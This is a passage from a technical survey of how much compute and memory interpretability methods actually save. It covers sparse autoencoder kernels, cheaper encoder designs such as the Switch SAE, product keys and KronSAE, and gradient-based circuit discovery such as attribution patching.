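| Feature gradient | How the error depends on each active score | 2BKd |
| Encoder gradient | How to change W_enc | 2BKd |
| Bias gradient | How b affects the error through the encoder | 2nd |

Dividing the dense total of 12Bnd by the sum of the last column gives

reduction in FLOPs = 6 / (1 + 4K/n + 1/B)

For 65,536 features, K = 128 and a batch of 4,096, compute falls by a factor of 5.95. The reduction can never exceed 6, the limit that Gao and colleagues give, because the sixth product would remain even if the other five took no compute. One of the five savings, in the bias gradient, doesn't come from sparsity. The code sums over the batch before multiplying by W_enc, which a dense implementation could also do. Compared with such an implementation, the limit is 5.

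The encoder product stays dense for the same reason as the gate in Cetin and colleagues' transformers: the SAE has to compute every score to find the K largest. (Designs that shrink the encoder are the subject of the next section.)

The scores also take up a lot of memory. For 4,096 tokens and 65,536 features, the 268 million scores take up 537 megabytes at two bytes each, while the scores that TopK keeps take up 3 megabytes, including their positions. An ordinary implementation writes the full set to main memory so that a second kernel can select from it. For the 16-million-feature SAE, the scores for one batch of 131,072 tokens would take up 4.4 terabytes, and Gao and colleagues split that SAE 512 ways.

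Once a training step has computed the encoder's scores, reusing them takes little compute. Many features in a large SAE stop activating during training, and Gao and colleagues revive them with a second loss, which trains the dead features to reconstruct whatever the live ones missed. This loss needs another decoder pass but no new encoder pass, so it adds only about 10% to the compute.

The limit of 6 also leaves out the optimiser. Adam updates every weight at every step, moving about 28 bytes per weight in 32-bit precision. An SAE with 65,536 features on activations of width 2,304 has 302 million weights, so an H100 needs at least 2.5 milliseconds for the update. At a batch of 4,096, the encoder product takes only 1.25 milliseconds at peak speed. Even if the other five products took no time, the whole step would be only 2.7 times as fast as the dense one. With Gao and colleagues' batch of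 131,072, the encoder product takes 40 milliseconds, so the update adds little to the total and the factor rises to 5.7.

### Kernels for the sparse products

Gao and colleagues wrote two main kernels. One multiplies a dense matrix by a sparse one and is used for the decoder's forward pass and the gradients of both weight matrices. The other multiplies two dense matrices but computes only chosen entries of the result, which suits the feature gradient because only active features need gradients.

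Each nonzero entry of z selects a direction of d numbers. The GPU can read these numbers quickly if they are adjacent in memory, as they are in Cetin and colleagues' models. In the usual layout of W_dec, consecutive numbers in a direction are n positions apart. A GPU fetches memory in pieces of at least 32 bytes, so it would use two bytes of each piece and discard the rest. Gao and colleagues therefore store the decoder matrix transposed, so that each direction is contiguous.

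Even then, the sparse decoder is memory-bound. For each active feature it reads 2d bytes and performs 2d FLOPs, or one FLOP per byte. With 4,096 tokens, 128 active features per token and a width of 2,304, the reads take 0.72 milliseconds on an H100 if the on-chip cache serves none of them. The dense decoder would take 1.25 milliseconds at peak speed, so a 512-fold cut in FLOPs would make the decoder only 1.7 times as fast. With 32 active features per token, it would be 6.9 times as fast. The speedup is larger when many tokens share the same features, because the cache can then serve some of the reads.

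Fusing the decoder's steps also reduces memory traffic, because a separate kernel for gathering the directions would have to write a temporary copy of them all, which takes 2.4 gigabytes in this example.

### Measured gains in training

T-Tech's *Flex SAE Kernels* is a public set of fused kernels written in Triton, a language for programming GPUs. The company published these times per training step for a dictionary of 65,536 features and activations of width 2,304.

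| Active features (K) | Compiled PyTorch | Triton | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8.8 ms | 5.6 ms | 1.6 |
| 64 | 11.7 ms | 6.3 ms | 1.9 |
| 128 | 18.9 ms | 8.0 ms | 2.4 |

The speedups come from fusion and better memory access rather than from fewer FLOPs, so they don't measure progress towards the limit of 6. The kernels take the active features and their scores as inputs, so they replace only the decoder, the loss and the matching gradients. The PyTorch version must already skip the zeros, because a dense multiplication would take as long for 32 active features as for 128.

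Each additional active feature adds about 0.105 milliseconds per step in PyTorch and 0.025 in Triton. Extending both trends to zero active features leaves roughly 5 milliseconds per step that the kernels barely affect. Because of this remaining time, no sparse kernel could double the speed at K = 32. T-Tech doesn't explain what takes up this time, or state the GPU and batch size.

The kernels accompany *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025). They cut the time per step by only 5% compared with OpenAI's sparse kernels, from 10.48 to 9.92 milliseconds. Fusion helped more with the paper's new loss, which averages the errors of the reconstructions from the strongest feature, the strongest two, and so on up to K, so that one SAE works at many levels of sparsity. Plain PyTorch stores every partial reconstruction, and at K = 128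 it took 43.9 milliseconds and 19.8 GiB, compared with 10.6 milliseconds and 2.9 GiB for the Triton kernel.

Balagansky and colleagues also tried computing this loss for only every eighth number of features, which in theory cuts its FLOPs eightfold and did not harm the results. But this could save almost no time, because the full version of the new loss took just 0.13 milliseconds longer than the ordinary one, in a step of 10 milliseconds.

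The theoretical saving is larger for cross-layer transcoders, relatives of the SAE that researchers use to trace computations through a model. Each feature reads from one layer and writes to that layer and all later ones, so a 36-layer model needs 36 encoder matrices and 666 decoder matrices. By the same count as above (without the bias), skipping the zeros could cut FLOPs by a factor of up to 57. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured speedup of 2.9 times on 128 GPUs, from 1.025 to 0.355 seconds per step.

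Most of that gain came from changes other than skipping zeros. Zhuo and colleagues first changed how they split the decoder across GPUs, so that the GPUs exchange the few active features instead of complete reconstructions. With this change alone, the decoder still multiplied by every zero, and the step took 0.552 seconds. Gathering only the active directions reduced the time to 0.436 seconds, and fusing the gathering with the scaling and summing reduced it to 0.355. The last improvement, like T-Tech's, left the number of useful multiplications unchanged.

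### JumpReLU and the cost of finding the active features

TopK gives every token the same number of active features. JumpReLU, the function in Gemma Scope's SAEs, sets a feature's score to zero if it falls below a threshold the SAE learns for that feature, so the number of active features varies from token to token. This makes the sparse decoder harder to run quickly, because the GPU first has to collect the nonzero scores in a compact list whose length isn't known in advance.

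An independent programmer wrote Triton kernels for running trained JumpReLU SAEs and timed them on an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU. For 32 tokens, 65,536 features, a width of 768 and 64 active features per token, the sparse decoder needs about a thousandth of the dense decoder's multiplications. Given a finished list, it ran 12.8 times as fast. Including the time to build the list, the speedup depended on how the program reserved memory:

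| Method | Time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Dense multiplication | 0.288 ms | 1.0 |
| Count the active features, then reserve exact space | 0.151 ms | 1.9 |
| Reserve fixed space, check for overflow | 0.115 ms | 2.5 |
| Reserve fixed space, no check | 0.041 ms | 7.0 |

In the second and third rows, the CPU has to wait for a number from the GPU before it can continue, and this wait takes longer than the decoding itself. The fastest version avoids this wait, but if a token has more active features than the reserved space allows, the program drops the extra ones without warning. A safety tool that loses features this way on unusual inputs may well be worse than a slow one. The advantage also shrank to a factor of 3.1 for a batch of 256, and with 4,096 active features per token, the sparse decoder was slower than the dense one even excluding the time needed to build the list.

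The programmer also reports speedups of 2.5 to 14 times on five published SAEs, using the version with the overflow check and replacing only the decoder. These figures are very unlikely to describe a full SAE pass. The encoder performs as many multiplications as a dense decoder, so if the two take about equally long, removing the decoder entirely would only double the speed. A monitor that only needs to know which features are active doesn't run the decoder, so a faster one wouldn't help it.

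### Supplying the activations

SAE training needs a constant supply of activations. One way to get them is to run the language model during training. Running Llama-3.1-8B through half of its layers takes about 7 billion FLOPs per token, and training an SAE with 32,768 features on the result takes 1.6 billion with dense products. Both jobs consist mostly of large matrix multiplications, so suppose their times have the same ratio. The SAE then accounts for 19% of the total, and by Amdahl's law, making it five times as fast speeds up the whole job by

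1 / (0.81 + 0.19/5) = 1.18

An SAE that took no time at all would raise this to only 1.23.

Saving the activations to disk allows many SAEs to be trained from one run of the model, but the files are large. A token of text takes up 2 bytes, while its activation at one position in the model takes up about 8,000 bytes, according to *Llama Scope* (2024), which describes a set of SAEs for the same model. An SAE processes activations so quickly that reading them from disk soon becomes the main bottleneck. *Llama Scope* therefore generated activations during training and kept them in a buffer that the language model refilled whenever it was half empty.

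Lieberum and colleagues stored the activations on disk. Eight billion tokens of activations from one position in Gemma 2 9B took up about 110 terabytes, and activations from all positions in two models took up about 19 petabytes. They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again. Reading them fast enough was harder. One of their SAEs, with 131,000 features, took 45 milliseconds per batch on eight of Google's TPU chips. A batch of 4,096 activations from Gemma 2 9B is 59 megabytes, so the disks must supply 1.3 gigabytes per second. If better kernels made the step five times as fast, they would have to supply 6.5 gigabytes per second. To reduce the load, the team set up servers that read each batch once and passed it to several SAEs in training.

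A smaller project ran into the same limit. On a cheap cloud GPU, an ordinary TopK SAE processed GPT-2 activations at only about 50 megabytes per second. A design whose encoder needed less compute raised this to about 550, more than twice what Amazon's standard download tools could sustain, so the developers had to write their own.

Compressing the stored activations gave little speedup in *How Small Can We Go?* (Yeung, 2026), which trained the same SAE on an A100 from GPT-2 activations stored in 32 bits per number and in 4. Training from the 4-bit version was at most 1.09 times as fast. At full speed the SAE needed about 367 megabytes per second of uncompressed data, which a good disk could deliver. When the CPU decompressed the data, training was slower than with uncompressed data, at 93,000 tokens per second instead of 117,000. Compression can still help where storage is slow. One run with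 uncompressed data trained at 41% of full speed because the cloud storage delivered only 269 megabytes per second.

Rounding stored activations saves space, but it affects which features the SAE learns. Yeung counted how many of the original features reappeared after retraining. When only the random seed changed, 23.0% reappeared, which provides a baseline. With simple 4-bit rounding, 15.6% reappeared, but rescaling each of the activation's coordinates before rounding raised this to 38.0% without using more space. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for cross-layer transcoders, reports files up to 3.6 times smaller with 8-bit numbers and ordinary compression. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) reports that training repeatedly on a smaller set of activations saved more, cutting storage by a factor of 8 to 64.

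### Memory as the limit on dictionary size

Larger dictionaries can distinguish more features, but GPU memory often limits their size before training time does. For activations of width 2,304, an SAE with 1,048,576 features has 4.8 billion weights. In 32-bit precision, the weights, their gradients and Adam's two running averages take up 72 GiB, and the scores for 4,096 tokens take up another 16 GiB. The total of 88 GiB exceeds the 79 GiB available on an H100.

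*How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, by chanind-goodfire at the interpretability company Goodfire, tests how much memory lower precision saves. With 262,144 features, using 16 bits for the weights and 8 for Adam's averages reduced peak memory from 49.6 to 22.5 GiB and the time per step from 0.179 to 0.127 seconds. A second technique recomputes the largest intermediate results in pieces instead of storing them. At 524,288 features, it halved the memory but made each step take 1.39 times as long. Together, the two techniques allowed an SAE with 1,048,576 features to train on one H100.

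Memory savings can vanish just as FLOP savings do. At first, all eleven combinations of precision that chanind-goodfire tried ran out of memory at the same dictionary size. The code kept a few small quantities in 32 bits for numerical safety, and whenever one of them was combined with the largest array in the computation, the software converted the whole array to 32 bits. Fixing this halved peak memory. Storing Adam's averages in 4 bits instead of 8 reduced their size from 9.1 to 4.8 GiB at a million features, but peak memory rose from 45.5 to 77.3 GiB because the library expanded both averages to 32 bits at every update. This expansion also made the step 23% slower.

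Lower precision also caused errors that did not show up on a standard benchmark of 113 classification tasks. With 8-bit averages, reconstruction errors on the unusually large activations at the start of a text were 23 times those of the full-precision SAE. Rounding the averages up or down at random, with probabilities that preserve their expected value, reduced this ratio to 2.1 and added 1.6% to the time per step.

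The million-feature run lasted only 200 steps, which is enough to show that an SAE of that size fits on one GPU but too few to show whether its features are good. Each step took 0.78 seconds for 4,096 tokens. At that rate, training on 500 million tokens, as in the smaller runs, would take about 27 hours. Computing six dense matrix products per step at the H100's peak speed would take about 4 hours for the same number of tokens.

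## Sparse autoencoders with cheaper encoders

Once sparse kernels have removed most of the decoder's arithmetic, nearly all the remaining arithmetic is in the encoder. An ordinary encoder scores every feature in the dictionary, but the SAE keeps only K of the scores. Three designs avoid part of this work. The Switch SAE scores only one section of the dictionary for each activation, product keys build every score from two short lists, and KronSAE applies a similar idea inside many small groups of features.

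A FLOP figure for such a design can refer to counted FLOPs, the arithmetic the method requires in theory, or executed FLOPs, the arithmetic a particular program makes the GPU perform. A program can produce the correct output and still execute a hundred times the counted FLOPs.

### Switch SAE

The Switch SAE, a design from 2024, borrows its structure from mixture-of-experts language models, which contain many sub-networks ("experts") and run only a few of them for each token. It divides the n features among N experts, each of which is a small SAE with its own encoder and decoder. A router, a matrix with one row per expert, scores the experts for an activation x and converts the scores to probabilities. Only the expert i with the highest probability p_i runs. Leaving out the bias terms, the reconstruction is

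x̂ = p_i · SAE_i(x)

The factor p_i is there so that training can adjust the router together with the experts.

With 128 experts, the Switch SAE compares each activation with only 1/128 of the dictionary, which explains the claim of up to 128 times fewer FLOPs per activation. The router adds some computation, so the actual reduction is smaller. Scoring a feature or an expert takes one dot product of two vectors of length d, so an ordinary SAE with 65,536 features computes 65,536 dot products per activation. A Switch SAE of the same size computes 512 for the chosen expert and 128 for the router, 640 in total, which is a 102-fold reduction. Each activation can use only its own expert's features, so several experts have to separately learn any feature that is useful in many contexts.

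The first write-up plotted reconstruction error against counted FLOPs. A reader then pointed out that the training code computed every expert for every activation and then masked out all but the chosen one, so it used far more FLOPs than the scaling curves showed. In the example above, code that does this executes 65,664 encoder dot products per activation, about 103 times the counted number and slightly more than an ordinary SAE needs. The opening figure of the later paper again plots error against FLOPs and number of parameters, not running time.

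Masking is a natural shortcut in research code because one large multiplication is easy to write and runs close to the GPU's peak speed, while skipping the unused experts means reorganising the batch first.

### Product-key transcoders

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested a design that actually computes fewer scores. The test used transcoders, whose encoders work like an SAE's, but which predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single activation.

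The design replaces one long list of scores with two short ones, a and b, and assigns each feature a pair of positions. The feature at (i, j) gets the score a_i + b_j, or zero if the sum is negative. Two lists of 256 scores can therefore index 65,536 features with 512 dot products instead of 65,536. To find the K best features, the program takes the K largest entries of each list, forms the K² sums and keeps the K largest. This search doesn't miss any of the K best features, because if K entries of the first list are larger than a_i, pairing each with b_j already gives K sums larger than a_i + b_j.

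Features in the same row or column share half of their encoder, so the design cannot represent arbitrary combinations of features.

EleutherAI trained these transcoders on three layers of SmolLM 2 135M, a small language model whose activations have 576 numbers. The dictionaries were 32 to 512 times as wide as the activations. The widest have 294,912 features, and two lists of 544 scores are enough to index them. The encoder then computes 1,088 dot products per activation, while an ordinary encoder computes 271 times as many.

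The measured training times were much less favourable. At moderate sizes, a product-key transcoder could have up to four times as many features as an ordinary one and still train faster. It needed the extra features because it reconstructed the output less well at equal size. At some sizes, the larger product-key version reached a similar error in less time than the ordinary one. At 512 times, however, it took longer to train than ordinary transcoders that reconstructed better. The results also differed between layers, and EleutherAI was unsure whether the design was worth using, though its features scored slightly higher on automated interpretability tests. Each run used only 0.3 billion tokens, but nothing in the trends suggested that longer training would close the gap in reconstruction.

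Memory explains part of the slowdown. The runs used a 48-gigabyte A40 GPU and a normal batch of 32 texts. EleutherAI had to reduce the batch to 4 for models 256 times as wide as the activations and to 2 for models 512 times as wide, so the widest models needed sixteen passes to process a normal batch. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the larger product-key models, since the largest ordinary transcoder was only 128 times as wide as the activations and already needed a batch of 16. EleutherAI expects that even larger ordinary transcoders would have slowed down more.

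The selection step probably contributed to the memory problem. It computes K² sums, which is fewer than the n scores of an ordinary encoder only when K is below √n. With 65,536 features, K = 32 gives 1,024 sums, K = 128 gives 16,384, and K = 256 gives 65,536. EleutherAI started training with K at four times the activation width, or 2,304, and lowered it over the first four fifths of the run. In the largest model, each list had only 544 entries, so at the start every pair was a candidate. With 32 texts of 2,049 tokens, the sums would fill 39 gigabytes at two bytes each. These additions add little to the FLOP count, which is mostly multiplications, but the GPU still has to write all the sums to memory and search them.

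### KronSAE

Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a more cautious factorisation. They work at T-Tech, the company that published the Triton kernels for sparse decoders. Their KronSAE divides the dictionary into h groups, or heads. Each head computes m "base" scores u_i and n "extension" scores v_j (n here is no longer the size of the dictionary), and every pair gives one feature with the score

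z_ij = √(u_i · v_j) if both are positive, and 0 otherwise

The dictionary has F = hmn features, but the encoder computes only h(m + n) dot products. A feature can be active only when both of its parents, a base score and an extension score, are active, so the operation resembles a logical AND. For example, one base score in a trained KronSAE responded to the suffix "-like", to compass directions and to spiritual ideas. Combining it with an extension score for regional descriptions produced a feature for directional terms only.

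Kurochkin and colleagues are more interested in this structure than in the lower compute, which they present as a side benefit. The KronSAE features they examined were easier for a language model to describe than those of an ordinary SAE. They also showed less absorption, in which a specific feature such as "lion" suppresses a general one such as "starts with L".

Relative to an ordinary encoder, the number of dot products is

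h(m + n) / (hmn) = 1/m + 1/n

The encoder needs half as many dot products as an ordinary encoder with m = n = 4, a quarter as many with m = n = 8, and slightly more with m = 1. In the early and late layers that Kurochkin and colleagues tested, m = 1 matched the ordinary SAE's reconstruction, while the settings that save compute reconstructed the activations slightly less accurately. They report a reduction of more than 40% in encoder FLOPs for a drop of less than 1% in explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. The factorisation worked less well with JumpReLU, the threshold function in Gemma Scope's SAEs. At 32 active features, it lowered explained variance from 0.813 to 0.790, whereas with TopK the two encoders were about equal.

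The table compares the three designs for a dictionary of 65,536 features and activations of width 2,304.

| Encoder | Dot products per activation | Reduction | Encoder weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65,536 | – | 151 million |
| Switch SAE, 128 experts | 640 | 102-fold | 151 million |
| Product keys | 512 | 128-fold | 1.2 million |
| KronSAE, m = n = 4 | 32,768 | 2-fold | 75 million |

Kurochkin and colleagues timed complete training steps, forward and backward, for both kinds of SAE on the same hardware. The time per step grew more slowly with activation width for KronSAE. They chart this result but don't state a speedup or name the GPU used for the test, although their experiments as a whole used about 330 GPU-days on H100s.

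KronSAE's simplified code suggests why width matters. It computes the base and extension scores, then builds all F feature scores before selecting the largest. Ordinary PyTorch builds the feature scores with three kernels, which multiply the pairs, add a tiny constant for numerical stability, and take the square root. For 4,096 activations in 16-bit precision and m = n = 4, these kernels move about 3 gigabytes, which takes an H100 at least 0.88 milliseconds. Halving the encoder multiplication saves only 0.63 milliseconds at peak speed, so the encoder's forward pass would become slower. If a compiler fuses the three kernels, the extra traffic takes only 0.24 milliseconds and KronSAE is faster.

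Both the saving and the extra traffic grow in proportion to the batch and the dictionary, so the break-even point depends only on the activation width. That width is about 3,200 without fusion and 900 with it. The two language models in the experiments have widths of 1,536 and 2,304. Real multiplications run somewhat below peak speed, which makes the saving larger than this estimate, but an unfused KronSAE encoder on models of that size would still gain little at best.

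The paper's formula counts only the K active features in the decoder, but the simplified code multiplies the whole feature vector, zeros included, by the decoder matrix, so it executes more FLOPs than the formula counts. If both SAEs ran this way, the forward pass with m = n = 4 would need 25% fewer FLOPs than the ordinary SAE, instead of the 50% given by the formula. A sparse decoder kernel, such as T-Tech's own, would restore the 50% saving.

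Measurements of ordinary SAEs indicate how much time a smaller encoder multiplication could save. With 524,288 features and low-precision training, chanind-goodfire measured 255 milliseconds per step of 4,096 tokens on an H100. The encoder's forward multiplication would take 10 of those milliseconds at the GPU's peak speed. Even if it ran at half that speed and took 20, removing it would make the step only 8.5% faster. Much of the remaining time may come from operations on the half million scores per token. A Switch SAE or product keys could also reduce that work by producing fewer scores, but the published version of KronSAE still builds all of them.

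### Turning counted savings into time

A FLOP-based comparison such as the Switch SAE's has a reasonable defence. Masking the unused experts gives the same output as skipping them, so the reconstruction errors and learned features are genuine. The FLOP axis then describes a future implementation that skips the work, and researchers shouldn't have to write fast kernels before publishing an idea. The strength of this defence depends on what that implementation would have to do and how much time it would save.

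The program would first have to group the activations by expert, which means sorting the batch by the router's choices and copying each group to adjacent memory. It would then multiply each group by its expert's weights and return the results to their original order. The next table gives the shortest possible encoding times on an H100 for the 65,536-feature example, including the router but not the sorting and copying.

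| Activations at once | Ordinary encoder | Switch SAE, skipping | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 µs | 0.9 µs | 102 |
| 4,096 | 1,250 µs | 103 µs | 12 |
| 131,072 | 40,000 µs | 503 µs | 80 |

The speedup is much smaller in the middle row than in the other two. With 4,096 activations, each expert receives about 32. The GPU has to read the weights of all 128 experts, just as it would for an ordinary SAE, but does very little arithmetic with each. A single activation needs only one expert's weights, and in a very large batch each expert has enough activations to keep the Tensor Cores fairly busy.

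The first row is for a monitor that encodes one activation at a time, where launching the kernels would take far longer than 0.9 microseconds. *On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations* (2026) timed feed-forward layers that keep only the largest activations and multiply only the matching rows of the second matrix. With an input width of 128 and 512 hidden neurons, the dense layer took 21 microseconds on a GPU. The sparse version took 31 microseconds with 3% of the neurons active and 37 with 10%, because selecting the largest values took longer than the multiplication it avoided. The sparse version was slower at every width up to 1,024. A fused kernel would be faster than the plain implementation timed here. But if a Switch SAE's encoder also took about 30 microseconds per activation, it would be 3 times as fast as the ordinary encoder, not 102 times.

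In training, the optimiser limits the gain further. A Switch SAE has as many weights as an ordinary SAE, and Adam updates all of them at every step, which takes at least 2.5 milliseconds here. Counting only the encoder's forward pass and this update, a batch of 4,096 would run 1.4 times as fast and a batch of 131,072 about 14 times as fast. Adding experts would not help much, since even an encoder that took no time would make the larger batch only 17 times as fast. Product keys almost halve the update time because they remove nearly all the encoder weights.

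*The Router Already Knows* (2026) tests grouping directly. It attaches a small dictionary to each expert of an existing mixture-of-experts language model and uses the model's own unchanged router to choose among the dictionaries. The program doesn't score or select from the dictionary of any expert that the model doesn't run. Grouping the work by expert in this way reduces the arithmetic, but it did not yet make the program faster in the paper's timing measurement. This one result doesn't rule out a better implementation, but it shows that replacing the mask with grouping may not be enough.

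The groups also need to be of similar size. If the experts are on separate GPUs and the busiest one receives four times the average number of activations, its GPU runs about four times as long as the average while the others wait. Designers of mixture-of-experts models usually add a penalty for uneven routing to the training loss. This helps on average, but an unusual batch can still overload one expert. The program then has to wait for that expert, reserve spare room for every expert, or drop some activations, which isn't safe in a monitor.

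Splitting experts across GPUs also requires sending each activation to its expert's GPU and sending the reconstruction back. H100s in the same server can exchange up to 450 gigabytes per second in each direction, so moving one activation of width 2,304 takes about 10 nanoseconds each way. Encoding it with an expert of 512 features takes 2.4 nanoseconds at peak speed. For small experts, sending the activation takes longer than processing it, so a dictionary of this size is better kept on one GPU.

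The Switch design makes most sense for very large dictionaries, where more of the theoretical saving in encoding could survive. If 128 experts shared 16 million features, the size of OpenAI's largest SAE, each would have 131,072. Encoding one activation would take about 610 nanoseconds, so the transfer would add little, and in a batch of 131,072 activations the encoder's arithmetic would take longer than its memory traffic. Encoding could then be nearly 128 times faster, although Adam's update would still limit the training speedup to about the same factor as before. The case for counting FLOPs is therefore much stronger for dictionaries with millions of features than for those with tens of thousands.

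Even then, communication software may not reach datasheet speeds. Language-model developers have worked on the same routing problem with far larger budgets. Nous Research's *Field Notes on Scaling MoE Expert Parallelism with DeepEP* describes an attempt to spread a model's experts over more GPUs with DeepEP, a communication library that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Throughput did not grow as the team expected. Using a profiler, which records how long each kernel runs, the team traced the problem mainly to the library's kernels for exchanging data between GPUs in the same machine.

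## Finding circuits with gradients, where the saving mostly survives

Sparse kernels and encoders that need less compute reduce the arithmetic within each run of a network, but methods for finding circuits can save more because they remove whole runs. In OpenAI's sparse transformers, researchers isolated a task's circuit by freezing every part the task didn't need. In an ordinary dense model, researchers usually change one internal value at a time and measure how much the answer changes, which can take thousands or millions of runs. A gradient can estimate all of these effects after a single backward pass.

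### Activation patching and its linear approximation

Activation patching starts with two prompts that differ in one respect. In a standard test called indirect object identification (IOI), the first prompt says that Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, and the model should complete the sentence with "Mary". The second prompt changes the names. The researcher runs the model on both prompts, copies one component's activation from the second run into the first, and runs the rest of the model again. If the model's preference for "Mary" changes sharply, the component matters for the task. A component can be an attention head, a neuron or an edge, which carries one component's output to a later one.

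Let a be the component's activation on the first prompt, a′ its activation on the second, and δ = a′ − a. If M is the score of interest, such as how strongly the model prefers "Mary" to "John", the component's effect is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Every component needs its own run. Attribution patching, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, replaces this measurement with a first-order approximation:

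Δ ≈ ∇M(a) · δ

The gradient ∇M(a) measures how fast the score changes as each number in a changes. The estimate would be exact if the score changed linearly between a and a′. One backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients in training, gives the gradient for every component in the model.

For N components, activation patching takes N forward passes plus the two that supply a and a′. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of N. The backward pass doesn't need to compute weight gradients, so it takes about as many FLOPs as a forward pass.

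### From hours to seconds

ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which Arthur Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, patches a model's edges one at a time and removes those with little effect. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the same effects with gradients. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) reports that, on an A100, ACDC took about 18,000 seconds (five hours) to find the circuit for one IOI prompt in GPT-2 Large, while EAP took less than 10 seconds.

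EAP is at least 1,800 times faster than ACDC, but it reduces the number of passes by a much larger factor. ACDC needs two forward passes per edge. GPT-2 Large has about 811,000 edges, using the method Wu and Barez use to count edges in other sizes of GPT-2, so testing them all would take ACDC about 1.6 million passes, while EAP needs three in total.

Timings of a variant called EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts, may explain some of the difference. On a model with a billion weights, each additional point added about 0.23 seconds to the time to find and test a circuit. Extrapolating to zero points leaves 3 to 5 seconds for everything else, so when a method needs only a few passes, other work takes up most of the running time.

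Batching also reduces the speedup from attribution patching, because patched runs don't depend on each other and exact patching can process many at once. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) timed both methods on Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons in each layer. Exact patching of every neuron in a layer took 53 to 125 seconds, depending on the task, and attribution patching took 0.3 seconds. That is a speedup of 190 to 430 times, although the number of passes falls by a factor of about 4,800. Exact patching took only 4 to 9 milliseconds per neuron, even though the GPU used, an L40S, needs about 43 milliseconds just to read the model's 32-bit weights once, because many patched copies share each read. However, these times are for a single layer, and one backward pass could serve all the layers, so attribution patching would gain more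 in an analysis of the whole model.

A speedup in the hundreds or thousands is still far larger than any in the previous cases. Attribution patching removes runs that consist of ordinary dense multiplications and take up nearly all of the original time. The remaining work is also dense, so nobody has to write a sparse kernel, skip scattered entries or sort a batch first. The forward and backward passes use kernels that engineers have tuned for training, and EAP can compute its edge scores by multiplying a matrix of activation differences by a matrix of gradients.

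### Time and memory outside the gradient passes

A backward pass needs more memory than a forward pass because it reuses many of the layers' intermediate results, which a forward pass can discard once the next layer has used them. Zhang and colleagues ran some of their tests in 32-bit precision with attention code that stores its full matrices. With those settings, the attention weights for one 2,048-token text in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, would take up 17 gigabytes. Prompts like the IOI sentence have only a dozen or two tokens, so the problem doesn't arise in most published tests. On long documents, the memory use would force smaller batches, as it did for EleutherAI's transcoders, or require recomputing results, as FlashAttention does.

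After scoring the edges, the program still has to choose which ones form the circuit. Selecting the edges with the highest scores took Wu and Barez less than 0.1 seconds. A more elaborate procedure, which starts at the output and repeatedly adds the most influential edge connected to the circuit so far, took 24 seconds for 10,000 edges and 730 seconds for 300,000. The two methods found circuits of similar quality on three test tasks. With the slower method, selection could take twelve minutes after only seconds of scoring.

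Testing a finished circuit can take much longer than scoring its edges. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that EAP scored the edges of GPT-2 in 1.6 seconds and those of a larger model in 5.9 seconds. A standard benchmark then reloads the model and tests circuits of ten different sizes, which adds 12 to 24 minutes whichever method produced the scores. Replacing EAP with a method that took no time would therefore shorten the whole job by less than 1%.

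### Corrections that can use up the saving

A straight-line estimate can be badly wrong. One attention head in GPT-2 ranks 7th in importance on IOI by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect 4.4-fold. Zhang and Wang write the error as

Δ − ∇M(a) · δ = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Their correction, published in June 2026, adds the term ½ δᵀHδ to the estimate. H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. The program computes the product Hδ without building H. It does this with a second backward pass through the gradient calculation, so it has to keep that calculation in memory.

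The correction uses one forward and two backward passes, so Zhang and Wang expected it to take three times as long as a single backward pass. On three models, it took 2.8 to 2.9 times as long as plain attribution patching, for example 2.2 seconds per prompt instead of 0.8. They attribute the small difference to caching. For edges, the ratio was 3.6 on GPT-2 but 1.0 on the larger model. On GPT-2, a version with five steps ran faster than the version with one, so timings of a few seconds clearly include a lot besides the passes.

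The correction often helps. On IOI in Llama-3.1-8B, one step cut the average error on the five most important heads from 19.8% to 8.4% of the range of true effects, and five steps cut it to 3.5%. On the same task in a smaller model, Pythia-410M, one step overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%, while five steps lowered it to 18%.

But one extra backward pass can't give a separate correction for every component. If the program multiplies H by the changes in all components at once, each component's result also includes its interactions with all the others, which activation patching leaves out because it changes one component at a time. When Zhang and colleagues examined all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B on IOI, a head's interaction terms were typically 77 times as large as its own second-order term. Isolating that second-order term takes a separate product for each component, so the compute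 again grows in proportion to the number of components. Zhang and Wang's runs on models with 8 and 9 billion weights took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours for at most 200 prompts. The longest run therefore took more than eight GPU-minutes per prompt, which suggests that it processed heads one by one.

Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along the path from a to a′, involves the same choice. Applying it to each head separately with ten points takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt on Llama-3.1-8B, which Zhang and Wang estimate would take 25 GPU-days per task. EAP-IG moves all components together, so it needs only one backward pass per point, but its scores include interactions between components.

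To save time, Zhang and Wang also propose correcting only the components whose estimates look unreliable. They report that this gives 97% of the benefit with 28% of the computation. However, their reliability score is |δᵀHδ| divided by twice the size of the estimate, so computing it already requires the product that the correction uses. The one-step correction then takes almost no further work, so skipping it saves almost nothing. The score could still save time by identifying the components where a correction with several steps is worthwhile.

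### Charging every method for its measurements

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues instead measured a few effects exactly. On a single prompt, their method, Guided-AP, patches 256 of a layer's 14,336 neurons. It chooses 64 to represent the whole layer and the other 192 because they have the largest estimated effects. It then adds the median error of the 64 neurons' estimates to the estimate for every unmeasured neuron. This works because many of the errors on a prompt have the same sign.

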